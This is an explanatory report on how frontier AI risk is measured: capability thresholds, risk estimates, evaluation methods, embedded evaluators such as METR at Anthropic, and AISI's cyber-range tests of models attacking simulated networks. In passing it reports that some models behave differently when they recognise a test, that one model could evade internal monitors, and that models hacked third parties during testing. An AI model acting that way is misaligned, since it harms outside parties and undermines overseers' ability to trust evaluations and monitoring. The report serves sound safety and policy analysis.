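A capability threshold relates more directly to the danger than any of these measures, but it is much less exact than a number of operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a typical example: a model that can help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 policy used almost the same wording but specified that the model must help them "significantly". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, relative to what they could do with the tools of 2021.

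OpenAI and Anthropic could test the same model, get the same results and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than a rival model already on sale. Under OpenAI's wording it is over the threshold, because it is compared only with what was available in 2021. Anthropic's wording does not specify a baseline, so testers who compare the new model with everything now available may conclude that it adds little. They could reach the same conclusion about each later model, even though the total help available to a terrorist kept growing.

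The wordings also cover different acts. A model that helps someone grow a known pathogen but not spread it fits OpenAI's description better than Anthropic's, which requires help with both creation and deployment. Only Anthropic's description covers a model that helps with a radiological device.

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave the most room for judgement. In a hypothetical trial, 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model, and 20 out of another 100 complete it without. A developer can truthfully describe this as an improvement of 50% or of ten percentage points. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten. Someone must also decide whether people who succeed at this task could make a weapon. A developer can leave less room for judgement by fixing the test and the passing score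 in advance, but it may later discover that the test was poor.

These decisions become harder as models approach a threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under the third of its safety levels, which are sets of required protections. But he thought the company's process for making these decisions was breaking down and could not be relied on for Claude Opus 5.

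Even a precise capability threshold may be set at the wrong level. Koessler and colleagues found that developers had mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. The resulting threshold can be too strict if few people who want to do harm can obtain the model, or if society is already well defended. Developers who set their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may also unintentionally accept much more risk from one than the other.

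### Working from a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Other industries set thresholds by first deciding how much risk of harm to accept. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must reduce it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

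For AI, such an estimate could begin with the number of people who try to cause a disaster. In a hypothetical case, there are 20 serious attempts a year to make and use a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If a new model raises the chance of success to 0.5%, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one every 10 years. The probability of at least one successful attack in a decade rises from 18% to 63%. If each successful attack would kill 10,000 people, the model adds 800 expected deaths a year.

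Now suppose that a government will accept an increase of no more than 0.01 attacks a year. With 20 attempts a year, the chance of success can rise from 0.1% to at most 0.15%. The developer therefore sets its capability threshold at the level of ability that would raise the chance of success to 0.15% without safeguards. A model that would raise it to 0.5% is far over the threshold, but a filter that denies the model's help to nine in ten attackers brings the average chance down to 0.14%. The increase is then 0.008 attacks a year, which is within the government's limit, so the developer may release the model.

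Koessler and her co-authors recommend using risk thresholds in this indirect way, to inform decisions but not determine them. They see several advantages. A developer that has to state its limit in advance cannot easily decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. It can also compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons by measuring both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. But a fixed limit gives the developer a reason to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how much risk a model's benefits justify. They think regulators have the best claim to make that decision.

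The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesses. If there are really 60 attempts a year, the filtered model adds 0.024 attacks a year and exceeds the limit. If the number of attempts could be anything from 5 to 80, and the chance of success with an unfiltered model anything from 0.2% to 2%, the increase could be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.5 attacks a year, a 300-fold range. The model may also prompt attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried.

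Experience corrects such estimates very slowly. Even at 0.1 attacks a year, there is a 61% chance that five years will pass without one, so a period without attacks is weak evidence that the model was safe. Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights. Nuclear engineers have few accidents to study, but they know the parts of a reactor well enough to work out how its failures might combine. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method assumes people can list the ways a system may fail. A general-purpose model works in too many settings for a complete list, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors can be hard to notice.

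Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, compare two leading proposals. One, scenario-based estimation, traces paths from a model's abilities to particular harms and estimates how likely and severe each path is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

The invented attack shows why these dependencies matter. Suppose it has four steps, with chances of success of 20%, 20%, 25% and 10%, which multiply to an overall chance of 0.1%. If the model makes the first step, planning, certain to succeed, the overall chance rises to 0.5%. But the people who need help with planning are probably also worse than average at laboratory work. If their chance of completing the other three steps is only a fifth as good, the overall chance is 0.18%, and the expected number of attacks is 0.036 a year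 instead of 0.1. A Bayesian network can represent this link between the steps, and analysts can update it as they get new test results or learn of real incidents. But it needs many more probabilities than a simple chain, and experts are not very good at estimating them.

Wisakanto and colleagues, whose more modest method is also reviewed in the workshop paper, estimate risk in bands instead of single figures and record the assumptions behind each band. This seems the most honest way to state risk for now, although a wide band may span the limit and leave the decision open.

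The law has moved ahead of these methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" techniques but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. Anthropic's draft bill put numbers on the harm but not on its probability. It would reportedly have let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). A court might well decide that one attack every ten years is not imminent, even when the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to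 revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

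## What a capability evaluation can and cannot show

A capability threshold is only as useful as the evaluation used to determine whether a model has reached it. The evaluation must measure what the model can do, not what it usually does for users. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, testers learn that its refusal training works but not whether it could answer correctly. They therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, or test a helpful-only version. One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but before a release the developer usually wants to show that the model lacks it, which is much harder.

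### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions that a computer asks the model and marks. A standardised set, which lets people compare models, is called a benchmark. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists two in common use for biology: LAB-Bench, on practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, on knowledge that might interest an attacker. Careful testers word each question several ways, because a model may answer one version correctly and fail another. Even then, a high score is evidence that the model knows the subject, but not that it can guide a beginner through laboratory work.

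An agent task gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal. METR, the independent evaluator that tested GPT-5, pays programmers to do the same tasks so that it knows how long each takes a person. One task of about eight hours, described in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. METR then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes in 2023, and GPT-5's was three hours in 2025. The method suits tasks with a clear right answer, which much real work does not have.

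In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge whether it would work. They can follow up on a partly correct answer, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. But a virologist who sees that an answer is correct may struggle to judge how much it would help someone without that training.

A controlled uplift study directly measures how much a model helps novices complete a task. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare the success rates. The difference is called the uplift. Researchers need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. If the task is laboratory work, the study can take months.

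The most realistic test simulates a large part of an attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials or targets. Testers then don't have to guess which step would stop a real attacker. But a realistic test can itself do damage. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had hacked third parties during testing.

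Developers rarely run all five on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts by comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can often stop testing. Otherwise, it tests for particular bottlenecks, such as laboratory skills, and simulates an attack only if it finds no remaining bottleneck. This saves money on weaker models. But the comparison cannot show that a model is safe if it outscores all its predecessors, and even two models with equal general scores may differ in a specific dangerous capability.

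### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Each success in a test gives a lower bound on ability by showing that the model can do at least that much. A decision to release needs an upper bound, because the developer has to know that no user, whatever their tools and patience, will get the model to do something much worse than the tests showed. A failed test does not provide an upper bound, since the model may have failed because the prompt was poor, a tool was missing, the test had a bug or the testers gave up too soon.

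Elicitation is the effort to rule out these explanations. Testers fix the bugs, supply the tools a criminal would have, try many prompts, allow the model more computation before it answers, and let it make several attempts. They may also train it further on similar tasks. How far they should go depends on the planned release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, further training is essential, because users can then do the same. Testers can stop when extra effort no longer raises the score, but this doesn't prove that nobody will find a better method, because the team has only weeks to test and millions of users have years to experiment after release.

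Developers can allow for what testers missed with a safety margin, by acting on a result below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer thinks a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete programming jobs that take a person 40 hours. The developer tests every three months during training, and the model's time horizon (the length of job it can complete) doubles every six months, so the horizon could grow by a factor of about 1.4 before the next test. The developer also expects better tools to multiply the horizon by 1.5. Together these make a factor of about 2.1, so the developer should add the safeguards when a test shows a horizon of 19 hours.

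The margin also has to cover the measurement's uncertainty. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The central estimate is below 19 hours, but the upper end of the interval is above the 40-hour danger level, so under this invented rule the developer could not release the model without the stronger safeguards.

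### What a hundred failures prove

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. Testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds less than about 3% of the time.

A persistent user will probably succeed even if each attempt has only a 3% chance of success. The probability of failing 100 times in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a user who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure matches the testers' confidence level because the user is repeating their experiment.

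| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance at that rate that a user succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To be confident that a user who makes 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers need about 5,800 trials without a success, or 58 for each attempt. Testers can run that many short questions on a computer overnight, but they can't run that many uplift studies.

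The calculation gives the worst rate consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may well be zero. It also assumes that the trials are independent and that the user is no better than the testers at working with the model. A hundred runs of one badly worded prompt are closer to one trial than to a hundred independent ones. Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone with 100 different recipes for a virus would have to try them in a laboratory, which would be far more expensive.

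### The same model with better tools

Suppose a model fails a 20-step task in all 100 trials in March, and the developer releases it. In September a user builds a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. With the new harness, the same model completes the task in 12 of 100 trials without retraining.

A small improvement at each step is enough to cause this. If the model had an 80% chance of getting each step right in March, its chance of completing all 20 was 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. At that rate, 100 trials produce no successes about 31% of the time, so the testers were only a little unlucky. If the new harness catches half the errors, the chance of getting each step right rises to 90%, and the chance of completing the task rises about tenfold, to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

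The March result was accurate for the model with the tools the testers had, but the developer mistakenly treated it as a fact about the model alone. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point in October 2026, saying that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

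Testers could have found a warning in March by starting the model at each of the 20 steps in turn. It would have passed about 80% of them, which is much more worrying than 0 out of 100. The developer could also repeat the test whenever tools improve, not only when it has a new model. If the model is hosted, the developer can still respond to a bad result in September by adding a filter or tightening access.

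### What went wrong with testing in 2025 and 2026

Models improved so fast that many benchmarks stopped distinguishing between them, which researchers call saturation. Lee traces this on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers replaced MMLU with harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in little more than a year.

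Saturation makes METR's time horizons less precise. The hardest tasks in its collection took people about 30 hours. Once Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these, METR had too few harder tasks to find the limit of the model's ability, so the interval stretched to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR can write longer tasks, but it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

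When a model scores too high for the existing tests to rule out a dangerous ability, developers rely on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research ability in earlier models. The company then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague, and they said no. The researchers knew the model well, but outsiders have good reason to discount a company's pre-release survey of its own staff.

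Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluators also have little time. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which was enough for question sets and agent tasks but not for a laboratory study lasting months. A company may use a model internally for weeks before any outsider examines it. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

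### Who tests, and how much they can see

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. An outsider can rarely tell from these exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

Some evaluators have had more access. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had greater access, including to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to those models' unedited written reasoning. An evaluator with this access can test a model directly, whereas a document review mostly checks the company's argument.

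Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which requires more confidential information, relies less on the company's own claims and covers risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even the best audit available today requires some trust in the company.

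They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold, because a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, need only periodic review, but a new release or a serious accident should trigger a new review.

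An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with lasting and roughly employee-like access to a developer, and could notice such changes as they happen. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

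METR published a first major assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

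In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was also slightly below two, but that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to two it was.

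METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. If so, the redactions may serve safety, but the public cannot check METR's conclusion and has to take METR's word for most of the case.

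Anthropic compares the arrangement with the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a blog post written before the company announced the detailed terms. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. METR has about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges thinks METR could not meaningfully check a company of thousands even if it were fully independent.

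The November assessment answers part of this criticism, because METR published a less reassuring figure than Anthropic's own and disclosed how much the company had removed. For now, METR provides better information about Anthropic but is not a regulator. It cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding and a legal right to stay would address Gyges's complaints about money and revocable access, but not METR's personal ties to Anthropic, which Gyges considers the most serious problem.

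### Whether the science is good enough to decide releases

Confidence intervals can be as wide as 5 to 66 hours, so it is reasonable to object that the science is too immature to be used to decide which models a company may release. A bad test could hold back a harmless model or, perhaps worse, officially certify a dangerous one as safe. The people who build and study the tests admit this weakness. Anthropic has called robust evaluations "extremely difficult to develop and implement", and *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) says that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thinks the gap between what models can do and what people can check is growing.

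Taylor's remedy is public, standardised tests, which would let outsiders compare developers. But a developer can train its model on a public test, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. A government could publish the test method and keep the questions secret.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should make testing mandatory before the release of the most advanced models and invest in the science at the same time. Microsoft develops AI itself and can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor, so it has some interest in the rule. But its argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a company that skips an imperfect test still has to decide whether to release the model, with less information.

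The immaturity of the science also matters much less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task than when it fails. If a model completes the task under realistic conditions, it has the ability, however crude the test. Only the conclusion that a model is safe because it failed depends on good elicitation, enough trials and a test that isn't saturated. A government could therefore require safeguards as soon as a model succeeds. If the model fails, the government could allow its release for a limited period and require new tests when better tools appear.

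## Testing for cyberattack capability

Hacking is easier to test realistically than most dangerous abilities because testers can build an imitation of a company's network, let a model attack it, and see whether it gets in. In 2026, models began to succeed at the hardest such tests the British government had built, so the debate is now about the implications of this ability rather than whether models have it.

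Testers measure three abilities. The first is finding flaws, which are errors in a program that an outsider could abuse. The second is exploiting a flaw by turning it into a working attack, though many flaws prove useless for this. The third is carrying an attack through a whole network, from the first machine the model can reach to the data or controls the attacker wants.

Short exercises are enough to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of them, which it sorts by the experience a person would need. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

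Scores on public exercises can mislead because the answers may have been in the training data. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The company suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may have been harder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discloses that the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported during the new test.

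### How testers score an attack on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group these steps into nine milestones and let each run continue for up to 100 million tokens.

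Testers can measure how many steps of an attack a model completes, the share of runs in which it reaches the goal, or the cost. Counting steps shows progress even in models that never reach the goal, but some steps are much harder than others, and testers can count steps only if they planned the route themselves. The success rate is easier to interpret but is based on few runs, because long runs are expensive.

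The cost of a run matters because an attacker can try again after a failure. If a run costs $100 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $330. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model is much weaker, but if a model at that price succeeded only once in a hundred runs, each success would cost $119. On a real network, though, the 99 failed attempts might well alert someone.

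### AISI's results from April to December 2026

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs and about 18 in the seven it failed to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not measure its ability to attack the industrial ones.

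A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

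AISI's short exercises were also becoming too easy for the newest models. In February the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could therefore no longer estimate how long a task would have to be before the model failed.

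The institute therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range had no planted way in, so that AISI could test whether a model would find a route the designers had not intended. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research department's systems and gave them no further instructions.

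AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time and cost |
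|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
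| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

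### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result shows what the models can do for someone who has bypassed those safeguards, stolen the weights or gained access inside the company, not what they can do for an ordinary customer.

Nobody was defending the network either. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. A security team working round the clock would have a fair chance of noticing an attack that takes 15 hours. The new models have also improved least at staying hidden. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes exercises that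 can include live defenders. With nobody defending, an AI attacker took over both of the networks taken from one commercial training platform, so undefended ranges of that kind are now too easy to be a good test.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal services directly. They might have succeeded without the mistake, but these runs can't show that. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

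Zero Energy had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old machines, which probably made it harder to attack than a real company. It also lacked the cloud services that most companies rely on, but it is unclear whether this made the attack easier or harder. A human expert guiding the model, a larger budget or better tools might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

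The December runs are strong evidence that a model can break into a network that professionals have tried to secure but nobody is monitoring. This is narrower than showing that a model can defeat any well-defended company, but it is still alarming because many smaller organisations don't monitor their networks either. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

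### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "High" if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing such a model.

A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also "Critical" if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This requirement covers the dangers of internal deployment.

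OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of it as an agent, including in training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and made the model generally available two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

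The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

OpenAI arguably gave Astra a stricter rating than its evidence required. OpenAI's experts saw the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks, but these two targets may not count as the "many" critical systems that one route to a Critical rating requires. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy later supplied better evidence for the other route, since the models devised their own attack from a single stated goal.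 How well that evidence fits depends on whether a network with a misconfigured router and no defenders counts as well protected.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to check requests and answers, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

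Monitoring is the weaker safeguard against Astra's own actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. Astra was better aligned than its predecessor in most tests, so it may be less likely to try. But OpenAI requires this monitoring in case the alignment tests have missed something.

On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI first warned about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. A revision could correct definitions that had proved vague. But a company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it can also make it less restrictive, so outsiders need to compare the old and new wording.

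### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks look much less sophisticated than those in the December tests. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency saw nothing in the AI agents' tools that a typical attacker could not already obtain.

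The NCSC had expected a rise in attacks for some time before it saw one. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Victims often discover attacks late, which may explain why the NCSC did not report until the end of November that the rise had begun in September. Organisations may also have started to look harder for signs of AI.

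Neither the filters on GPT-6 Astra nor a delay to its release would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC describes. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and an organisation that has not fixed an old flaw is vulnerable to much weaker models than Astra. The illegal resellers are an exception, because developers can try to detect them and close their accounts. Otherwise, installing updates and controlling who can log in to what remain the most useful measures.

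The tests are a better guide to what may come next. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's ability will appear between January and early April 2027. AISI does not predict this, because the open-weight models it tested had not yet matched the sudden improvements of April 2026. But defenders who wait until such a model appears will have no time to prepare.

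### Giving defenders access first

Restricting a model that is good at hacking also restricts people who use it to repair software. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

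Developers have tried to help defenders without helping criminals by choosing who gets access first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the software's makers can use it to fix 150 a month. Criminals will have an equally capable open-weight model in five months. If the makers get access today, they will have fixed 750 flaws by then, leaving 250. If the developer withholds its model from everyone for two months, they will have fixed only 450, leaving 550. The delay would not hold back the open-weight model, so criminals would have more than twice as many flaws to exploit when it arrived.

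These figures assume that customers install the fixes, which may take months in a hospital that cannot easily switch off its equipment. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company that runs an automated agent on its own network has to worry about the agent breaking its systems, which a criminal attacking the company doesn't much care about. Early access therefore helps defenders less than one would expect from the number of flaws they find.

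Anthropic ran the most prominent early-access programme of 2026. It announced Mythos Preview in April alongside an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partners later received the stronger version that completed both of AISI's older ranges. In June, the American export order that shut down Fable 5 also ended access to its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for the defenders Anthropic had chosen.

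OpenAI instead released Astra to the public and restricted only its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers received these first, and the company planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else got a version with stricter filters. OpenAI warned that the filters would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and admitted that they would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

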